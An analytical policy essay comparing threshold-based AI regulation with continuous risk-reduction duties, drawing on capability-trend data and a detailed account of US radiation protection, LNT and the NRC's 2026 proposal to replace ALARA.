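# Regulating AI risk that rises continuously rather than crossing a threshold

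## Thresholds, limits and risks with no safe level

Most rules for advanced artificial intelligence use thresholds. A law or company policy sets a value, usually an amount of computation or a level of dangerous ability, and developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties. Radiation protection and British safety law have long been based on the assumption that harm can rise gradually from zero, with no safe level. They require whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it for as long as doing so is reasonable. Which approach suits AI depends a good deal on whether its danger rises gradually or in jumps.

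The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation). Suppose one company trains two models on similar data, the first with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and the second with 10.1 × 10^24. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the company must run evaluations of the second model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware against intruders. It has none of these duties for the first model unless the regulator brings that model under the rules on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). The models differ by 2 percent in computation and probably by very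 little in what they can do. Yet a model trained with a hundred times the computation would carry the same list of duties as the second. What could justify treating two such similar models so differently, and should the law require further risk reduction on either side of the threshold?

### Three shapes of harm

A dose-response curve relates the amount of a hazard to the harm it causes. On a threshold curve, harm begins only above a certain dose, as with certain radiation injuries to tissue. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in 2026, a fixed limit is appropriate for these injuries because observation or experiment can locate the threshold and a limit below it prevents the injury.

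For cancer, by contrast, the Commission adopted the linear no-threshold model (LNT) when it last overhauled its standards, in 1991. The model assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so no dose is free of risk. More radiation makes a cancer more likely but not more severe. The Commission conceded at the time that the evidence did not firmly establish any effect at very low doses. It chose the model as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold.

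A curve can also stay close to zero at first and then climb faster and faster. The table compares the three curves, each scaled so that a dose of 100 units carries a risk of 1. It gives the benefit of cutting the dose by 10 units near the top and near the bottom. The numbers are illustrative.

| Curve | Risk at dose D | Benefit of cutting 100 to 90 | Benefit of cutting 20 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
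| Threshold at 50 | 0 up to 50, then (D − 50)/50 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Linear no-threshold | D/100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steeply rising | (D/100)³ | 0.271 | 0.007 |

On the threshold curve, a limit at 50 removes all the risk, and requiring a lower level would spend money for no benefit. On the straight line, only a limit of zero removes all the risk. Cuts of equal size reduce the risk equally anywhere on the line, so where to stop has to depend on the cost of the next cut. The cubic curve has no safe dose either, but a cut near the top reduces the risk almost forty times as much as an equal cut near the bottom. A regulator facing this curve would want requirements that get stricter as the dose rises, and could be fairly lenient at low doses. However, the curve is easy to mistake for a threshold unless it is examined closely.

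Finding out which curve applies is hard even with decades of data. Cataracts have long counted as a threshold injury, but the Commission's proposal acknowledges research suggesting that they may, like cancer, have no threshold. In a toxicology paper, *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009) compared a curve that a National Research Council committee had offered as an example, built on a log-normal distribution, with one built on a gamma distribution, another standard choice. The two curves agree fairly closely over most of the range that data can reach, but at the dose where the committee's curve gives a risk of one in 100,000, the gamma curve gives one in 100. The data do not favour the committee's choice. When the researchers fitted the log-normal and two rival distributions to 198 data sets on human variability, the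 log-normal fitted best in only 38, and the differences in fit were mostly tiny.

The mathematics in that paper also shows how individual thresholds can produce a smooth curve. Suppose each person has a threshold dose, and these thresholds follow a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of people harmed at dose D is then Φ[(log D − μ)/σ], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share rises smoothly with dose, even though each person goes from unharmed to harmed at a single point. Something similar could well hold for the misuse of AI. An attacker may succeed only if a model supplies a specific piece of missing knowledge. If many attackers each lack a different piece, the expected number of successes can still rise smoothly as models improve, and a regulator would then find no threshold in the total.

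### Forms of rule

A *trigger threshold* is a value above which extra obligations begin. Under American banking law, a bank with $250 billion in assets faces heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve but may keep growing. A *limit* is a value that nobody may exceed. American law caps the lead in accessible parts of children's products at 100 parts per million, and a toy with more is unlawful. Bommasani and colleagues, like many writers on AI policy, call both "thresholds", which obscures this difference. The EU's 10^25 threshold is a trigger, because training a larger model is legal.

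A *continuous duty* is an obligation that becomes more demanding as the risk grows, rather than taking effect at a threshold. The American version is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", under which operators keep reducing radiation exposure below the legal limit as long as the reduction is worth its cost. The British version is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

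These forms can work together. In American radiation safety, dose limits have set the maximum and ALARA has kept exposure below that maximum (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Commission now proposes to drop ALARA and keep the limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million, and applies the ALARP duty between those levels.

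Company policies for AI mix the forms too, though less explicitly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability levels that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. If a model reaches one of these levels before adequate controls are ready, the company is supposed to hold it back, so the level acts as a limit until they are.

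### Compute, capability and risk

Each of these rules must be based on some quantity, and there are three main candidates for AI. A *compute threshold* is a trigger set in training FLOP. A *capability threshold* is triggered by something a model can do, such as giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is a stated probability of harm of a given size, and can serve as a trigger or a limit. For example, American aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

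Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but regulators care about risk.

Training compute is an imprecise guide to a model's capability, and it is becoming less precise. Better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can change a finished model's risk without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question. A developer can also get comparable ability from much less training through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise finds that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, now accounts for less of its performance than it did, relative to reinforcement learning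 and computation at the time of use. *Pretraining loss* is an intermediate measure between compute and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts held-out text after pretraining, and is the logarithm of perplexity. Unlike a FLOP count, it reflects gains from better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining.

The risk from a model depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Capability thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that they often leave out these outside factors. The same model could therefore be tolerable in one year and dangerous in another, with no change in its test scores.

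Risk thresholds would avoid this problem if anyone could estimate the risk reliably, but Koessler and her co-authors think nobody can yet. They recommend using compute as a first filter, basing most decisions on capability thresholds, and using risk thresholds mainly to help set the capability thresholds. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

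A rule based on risk has to specify which kind. *Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards. *Marginal risk* is what a model adds to the risk that would exist without it, so it depends on a baseline, and developers choose different ones. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that, when risk rises smoothly, a developer can also shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A rule that tolerates two units of risk per release would allow ten releases that each add one unit but block a single release that adds ten, even though the total is the same. The post floats a cap on how fast marginal risk may grow, though its author knew of nobody who had proposed one.

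### A natural break and a useful line

Arguments about thresholds often conflate two claims. The first is that danger has a natural break, a point below which models are safe and above which they are not. Evidence on how AI capability grows bears directly on this claim. The second is that a line is administratively useful, which can be true even if risk rises smoothly. For example, a bank does not suddenly become dangerous when its assets reach $250 billion, but the threshold helps the Federal Reserve focus its limited staff on the banks whose failure would do the most harm.

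Bommasani and colleagues, an expert group that reported at the request of California's governor, defend thresholds as useful without claiming that risk jumps at the threshold. They call thresholds imperfect because "most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries". They add that a threshold favours what is measurable over what matters. They still consider thresholds necessary, because a threshold spares small firms burdens they could not carry and narrows the regulator's focus.

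A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists and observe its effect on the public only after release. A duty concerning training data is of little use if the developer learns only after training that it applies. The group also wants outsiders to be able to check who is covered. It cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether they fell within its scope, which may explain why so few visibly complied. Continuous duties face a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and the developer usually knows the most.

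Even so, the group advises against using training compute alone. It suggests that compute may work best as an easy first screen, and wants regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as update the threshold.

Proof that capability rises smoothly would refute the claim that a threshold marks a natural break, but not the claim that it is a useful place to draw a line. Even if a threshold is easy to administer, that is no reason to think a model just below it is safe. A threshold can also become outdated as algorithms improve, and developers can design models to fall just under it, for instance by distillation. Where risk rises smoothly, models below the threshold still pose real risk that developers have no duty to address.

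Eight cases follow, starting with American radiation protection and the British duty to reduce risk, because both have decades of practice with hazards that regulators assume have no safe level. Another reason to look outside AI is that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, while AI has relied mainly on developers governing themselves, as Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. The other six cases were chosen because they attach duties to very different things. They are laws that require reasonable risk reduction, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's move from fixed capability tiers to regular risk reports, thresholds derived from expected harm, and OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss.

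## Does AI danger rise smoothly?

A continuous duty makes most sense if AI danger grows gradually. Whether it does depends on capability, risk and realised harm (the damage that has occurred), and these can change at different rates. Researchers have measured capability in some detail but have much less data on risk and harm.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In multi-digit arithmetic, for instance, models scored close to zero over a wide range of training compute and then improved steeply. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, a threshold could mark a real jump in danger, but a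 regulator would not know where to set it until some model had crossed it.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring, under which an answer with one wrong digit earns no credit. When they gave partial credit in arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with scale.

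Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 10 | All 10 correct | All 100 correct, in a longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 37% |

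In a ten-step task, raising the accuracy per step from 80 to 95 percent adds only one and a half correct steps on average, but it raises the chance of completing the whole task from about 11 percent to about 60 percent. In a longer task, a model fails almost every time at 95 percent accuracy per step and succeeds more than a third of the time at 99 percent. Anyone who recorded only completed tasks would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

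All-or-nothing scoring explains many jumps in test scores, but those jumps can still be dangerous. An attacker needs a working attack and gains little from completing nine of its ten steps. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore be the right way to measure danger even when it gives a misleading picture of how capability grows.

### A common scale for capability

A single test is a poor basis for a trend because models score near zero on it for a while, then improve quickly, and then get almost everything right. To address this, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's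 capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of one half.

A statistical fit estimates all these values together, using the models that different tests have in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the fit uses no information about time or compute, so the method does not force the trend to be smooth.

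The best models have improved fairly steadily on this scale, with one clear acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that they gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

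This change looks like a jump in capability as well as a faster rate of improvement. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 on the index, while the best non-reasoning model at the time, which Google released within a week of o1, scored 135.2. At 6 points a year, the difference is more than a year of progress, though the index is uncertain by several points.

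The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch also warned that the other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

The pace may have picked up again in late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and at 14 points a year the record would have reached about 168 in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The comparison is rough because Epoch had just changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method's results also depend on how it handles perfect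 benchmark scores, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). This probably matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

A single number also hides how much a model's abilities vary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where it trailed an older Claude model (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

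### Capability depends on the budget

In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how much computation an agent could use on each task, whereas most test scores treat capability as a fixed property of a model. AISI measured computation in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at that success rate rose to about 14 hours. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

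The ten-step task helps explain such large gains. If a model can check each step and retry once when it fails, with the same chance of success, its chance per step rises from 80 to 96 percent. Its chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 11 to 66 percent, with no change in the model. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

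A capability threshold therefore needs to specify a compute budget for testing. The same model could fall below the threshold when tested with little compute and above it when tested with more, and a well-funded attacker may be able to use more than the evaluator did. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones. Over the past year's releases, the trend in AISI's cyber tests was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the measured speed of progress also depends on the budget.

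### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

The strongest recent candidate for a jump in capability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first released only to selected partners, for finding and fixing software flaws. In the model's system card, the developer's report on a new model, Anthropic plotted its models on its own version of the Epoch index. Scores had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. The rate then increased to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times as fast) if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, or to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times as fast) if it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On the published graph, Mythos Preview is roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6. That gain took two months, compared with about six at the earlier rate.

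The two estimates differ widely because the new slope rests on so few models. Anthropic's scores also come mostly from internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, an unofficial online summary, notes that they are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the result to the public scale and found a smaller jump, although at least one score in his chart does not match Epoch's figure. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

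The cause of the jump is also disputed. Anthropic credited human research rather than help from AI, but said it could not publish the details that would prove this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the gain. If the cause was an unusually large model, the jump would be a one-off. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Epoch's public series, which does not include Mythos Preview, still followed a straight line that summer. Anthropic's jump was probably real, but it is weak evidence of a lasting change across the industry.

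### Why risk can have kinks

Even if capability rises smoothly, risk may not. One reason is that an attack fails until its last step works, so a small gain in capability can turn failure into success. Across many attackers, these jumps add up to a smooth rise only if the attackers lack different knowledge. A model that learns to break one widely used program helps everyone who wanted to break it, and the total risk rises sharply.

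Defenders also adapt. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fixing these flaws reduces what later models can attack. But attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Risk could fall for a while as models improve, then climb once attackers can exploit a fix faster than users install it.

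AI that speeds up AI research could make capability grow at an accelerating rate. If the rate of progress is constant, capability follows a straight line. If the rate is proportional to capability, growth is exponential, and if it rises with the square of capability, the curve goes to infinity in a finite time. Epoch included this last kind of curve among its eight candidates. Several accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

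The strength of this feedback depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research. In an informal poll at Anthropic, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic judged that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain would already speed up progress about 1.75 times. If the speed of progress grows as a power of researchers' productivity, Greenblatt's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.4. Anthropic's implies about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress only about 1.3 times.

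Releasing a model can cause a sudden jump in risk. A model that only its developer's staff could use on Monday may be available to millions of people on Tuesday, with the same capability. If anyone can download the model, the release is also hard to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule based only on capability would not account for this increase in risk.

### Smooth but too fast for annual rules

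AI capabilities can rise smoothly and still outpace regulation. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a steady rise of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase, each year. A rule written when agents could manage two-hour tasks would come up for its first annual review when they could manage 14-hour tasks, and for its second when they could manage tasks of nearly 100 hours.

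Regulators could review their rules more often, or tie duties to a measured quantity so that they tighten automatically. Automatic tightening would need measurements that keep up with the models, but METR researchers found in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

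### What the evidence establishes

The evidence supports a fairly steady rise in broad averages of AI capability, with a jump and a change in the rate of improvement around the time reasoning models arrived. Scores on particular tasks can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. It is unclear whether the pace changed again in late 2026, or whether abilities outside mathematics and programming have followed the same path.

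Nobody has measured a dose-response curve for AI risk, and the estimates of expected harm behind some proposed thresholds do not amount to one. There are good reasons to expect kinks in the curve, and the browser test shows that one of the mechanisms that could cause them works in practice, but no data show where the kinks lie or how large they are.

There is even less evidence on realised harm. The surge in disclosures shows that people are finding more flaws, but not whether criminals are exploiting them. Epoch data highlighted by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Defenders may have kept ahead, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models, or victims may not yet have noticed. A few months of flat figures cannot show whether the level of risk is safe or the harm is delayed.

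## Radiation protection in the United States

Radiation, unlike AI, has a measured dose-response curve, at least at high doses. Much of the data behind it comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For half a century, American regulators have extended that curve down to doses too small for anyone to observe the harm, and have required nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep reducing those doses. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear energy and radioactive materials, proposed to keep using the extended curve but drop the requirement to keep reducing doses.

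American regulators measure dose in rem, a unit weighted for biological effect. A millirem (mrem) is a thousandth of a rem. The average American receives about 620 mrem a year from natural and human-made sources, and a flight from coast to coast adds about 3.5 mrem, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

### Evidence at low doses

In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, advised keeping doses "as low as practicable". In 1977 it distinguished injuries that occur only above a threshold dose from effects such as cancer that occur by chance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted most of the 1977 system in 1991, along with the linear no-threshold model (LNT).

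Among the bomb survivors, the risk of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. At lower doses, ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases in the data increasingly hide any effect. Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, said researchers have good data down to 10 rem and almost none below it (Zhang, *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements*, 2026). The annual limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem, a hundredth of that dose.

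A calculation shows why data are so scarce. About 20 percent of Americans die of a solid cancer, and the NRC's proposal uses a risk of 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem. Suppose researchers follow N people who each received d rem until all of them have died, and know exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without the radiation. The radiation adds 0.0005dN deaths on average, while the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(N × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4√N. For the added deaths to equal two standard deviations, N must be (1,600/d)².

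| Dose per person | Added risk of fatal cancer | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rem | 0.5 percentage points | about 26,000 |
| 1 rem | 0.05 percentage points | about 2.6 million |
| 0.1 rem | 0.005 percentage points | about 256 million |

Real studies need even more people, because smoking, diet and general health also affect cancer rates and researchers can only partly correct for them.

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) follows about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Under the ideal conditions of the calculation, a group that size could reveal the effect of roughly 3 rem per person. The Million Person Study, which compares American workers' dose records with their causes of death, could detect the effect of a somewhat lower dose. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the results of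 both studies so far support a linear relation between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The Million Person Study has struggled to get steady funding, and Little thought $5 million or $10 million would be enough to complete it.

The main scientific objections to LNT come from biology. Cells repair damaged DNA, a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose at once, and small doses may prompt cells to strengthen their defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that these mechanisms complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. But its staff argued in 2012 that a true threshold was unlikely, because either repair would have to work perfectly at low doses or a single track of radiation would have to be unable to cause an effect. The NRC also cites *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), which analysed data on doses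 of 10 rem or less and concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers.

Many scientists allow for a weaker effect at low doses by dividing the slope of the line by a correction factor, though its value is uncertain. With a factor of two, each rem would carry half the risk and each safety measure would be worth half as much, but there would still be no safe dose. The evidence against a threshold anywhere near the workers' limit is fairly strong, but the evidence on whether the line is exactly straight below a few rem is much weaker.

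In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, based partly on hormesis, the idea that small doses of radiation are good for people. Among other things, the petitioners asked the NRC to set the limit for workers at 10 rem a year, raise the public limit a hundredfold to match, and end both ALARA and the stricter limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC rejected the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for basing regulation on hormesis, and noted that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported doing so.

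### Justification, limits and ALARA

The first of the three principles in the ICRP's system is justification, which requires an activity that exposes people to radiation to do more good than harm. In the United States, Congress and the NRC largely settle this through legislation and licensing, so an operator does not have to justify each task separately.

The second principle is limitation. A worker may receive up to 5 rem a year and a member of the public up to 0.1 rem. In 1991 the NRC chose the workers' limit so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death at work in other industries. The ICRP soon recommended a stricter average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC declined to adopt it. A person who received the public limit every year for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem. At a risk of 0.0005 per rem, this would add 0.35 percentage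 points to a 20 percent lifetime risk of dying from cancer. Under LNT neither limit marks a safe dose, and the NRC writes that the annual limits for workers "should not be viewed as demarcations of safety".

The third principle is optimisation, which American rules have expressed as ALARA since the 1970s. Operators train workers in ALARA, track individual and collective doses, have safety committees oversee complex jobs, and design buildings and equipment to reduce exposure. ALARA also has numerical targets, such as exposing nobody to more than 3 mrem a year from a nuclear plant's wastewater.

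### The price of a person-rem

Deciding what is "reasonably" achievable under ALARA requires comparing cost with benefit. The NRC does this by putting a price on collective dose, which is the sum of the doses everyone receives, measured in person-rem. Suppose new shielding would spare ten workers 0.2 rem a year each for ten years, a total of 10 × 0.2 × 10 = 20 person-rem. The NRC values a person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, so the shielding is worth up to $104,000. The plant should install it if it costs $80,000 but need not if it costs $150,000.

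The NRC calculates this price by multiplying the risk of fatal cancer per rem by the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A price of $5,200 implies a value of $10.4 million per life at the proposal's risk of 0.0005 per rem, and would imply about $8.7 million at a risk of 0.0006. At the proposal's risk, the shielding prevents 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 expected deaths, so the plant has a one in 100 chance of saving a life for its $104,000.

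This method depends on LNT. Adding up doses across people and years makes sense only if a rem carries the same risk whoever receives it and whatever they have received before. If radiation caused cancer only above a threshold dose, and these workers' doses were below it, the shielding would prevent no cancers and be worth nothing. The price also marks the point where costs equal benefits, whereas the British duty can require spending well beyond that point.

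### The charge that ALARA has no stopping point

Formally, a plant can stop reducing doses once the next reduction would cost more than $5,200 per person-rem. Critics say that no plant stops there in practice. Because every reduction has some benefit under LNT, an inspector can always ask why a plant has not adopted an available measure. Managers who fear a penalty may find it easier to pay for the measure than to argue that it is unreasonable. Once several plants have adopted it, a plant without it looks careless, so the expected level of protection keeps rising.

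The NRC now largely accepts this account. It writes that operators and regulators have often applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point", and that the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that a plant will use any available means to reduce the dose. As evidence, it points to companies' spending benchmarks, which vary widely and generally far exceed the NRC's price. A company that paid $20,000 per person-rem, for instance, would spend up to $400,000 on shielding worth $104,000 at the official price. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that people "just drove doses as low as possible" and that the "reasonable" part got lost. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, likewise says that ALARA often leads to minimising doses rather than balancing costs and benefits.

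Defenders reply that this misreads ALARA. When the NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, it explained that a plant complies if it takes reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, even if the doses are not the lowest possible. It still considers that description correct. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, supports the principle but told Nuclear News that people had "consistently misinterpreted" it. The NRC considered only clarifying the rule but concluded that this would not solve the problem permanently.

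Spending above the official price is also weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because companies benefit from low doses in other ways. Bahadori pointed out that workers who think their jobs have become riskier may demand more pay. Very low emissions also make it easy for a plant to rebut claims that it is harming its neighbours. Doses have fallen under ALARA, and the NRC says that most workers receive only a small fraction of the legal limit. It calls this reduction in risk a net benefit, though it thinks operators have probably been too cautious in achieving it.

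The NRC estimates that its proposal would save industry $9.53 million a year and federal and state regulators another $948,000. These savings are modest compared with the price of a single nuclear plant, which Pappas notes can exceed $30 billion. At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, the total saving is equivalent to about 2,000 person-rem a year, or one expected cancer death. If the change raised the annual collective dose by more than that, it would do more harm than good by the NRC's own measure.

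The small savings estimate does not prove that ALARA has been cheap. Existing plants already own their shielding and may keep their current programmes, and the NRC could not quantify every effect, so the estimate could miss savings in the design of new reactors. The spending benchmarks support the claim that plants often spend more than the official price, but neither the benchmarks nor the savings estimate shows that ALARA has added much to the cost of nuclear power.

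### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, which it said "lack sound scientific basis", and to consider fixed limits instead. It also said the existing approach made plants protect people against radiation below natural levels. In July a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, recommended abolishing ALARA and raising the dose limit for the public, partly to increase acceptance of radiation.

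The Energy Department acted first, although the order had not told it to change its rules. It regulates its own reactors and some that contractors run. According to Zhang, it began removing ALARA in the autumn of 2025 and reportedly told nuclear companies but not the public. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a memorandum that removed the principle from all the department's directives and regulations. The department said its new orders cut redundant administrative work without loosening safety rules. Zhang noted in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026) that the department held no public rulemaking.

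The NRC regulates commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, and it must consult the public before it changes its rules. In March, unnamed sources told E&E News that the NRC's draft would drop both LNT and ALARA (*NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard*, 2026). If they were right, the NRC later changed its mind, because the proposal it released on 1 July and formally published two weeks later describes LNT as the most appropriate model available.

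The NRC had considered basing its whole system on fixed dose limits and mostly just checking that doses stayed below them. For cancer, this would require a dose below which radiation does no harm, and the NRC concluded that science does not support one. Keeping LNT may also help the rule survive in court. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) point out in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the NRC had reached the same conclusion in 2021 and that little new evidence has appeared since.

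### The graded approach

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which operators would have to take stronger precautions as doses approach the limit. It gives three examples of steps for workers.

| Expected dose in a year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 100 mrem | Train workers in radiation safety |
| Above 500 mrem | Monitor each worker's dose |
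| Above 5 rem | Follow a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |

Kriha and colleagues point out that the first two steps are already law. The duty between the steps would change. Under ALARA, operators must also look for reasonable reductions at 300 mrem or at 3 rem, where no new step applies.

The third step would become easier to use. Workers can already exceed the annual limit of 5 rem in exceptional circumstances, but no operator has used that procedure since the NRC created it in 1991. A simpler alternative would let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total for that year and the previous four stayed within 25 rem. Plants now sometimes bring in extra workers to share a job so that each stays under the annual limit. Under LNT, sharing the same total dose among more people does not reduce the expected number of cancers.

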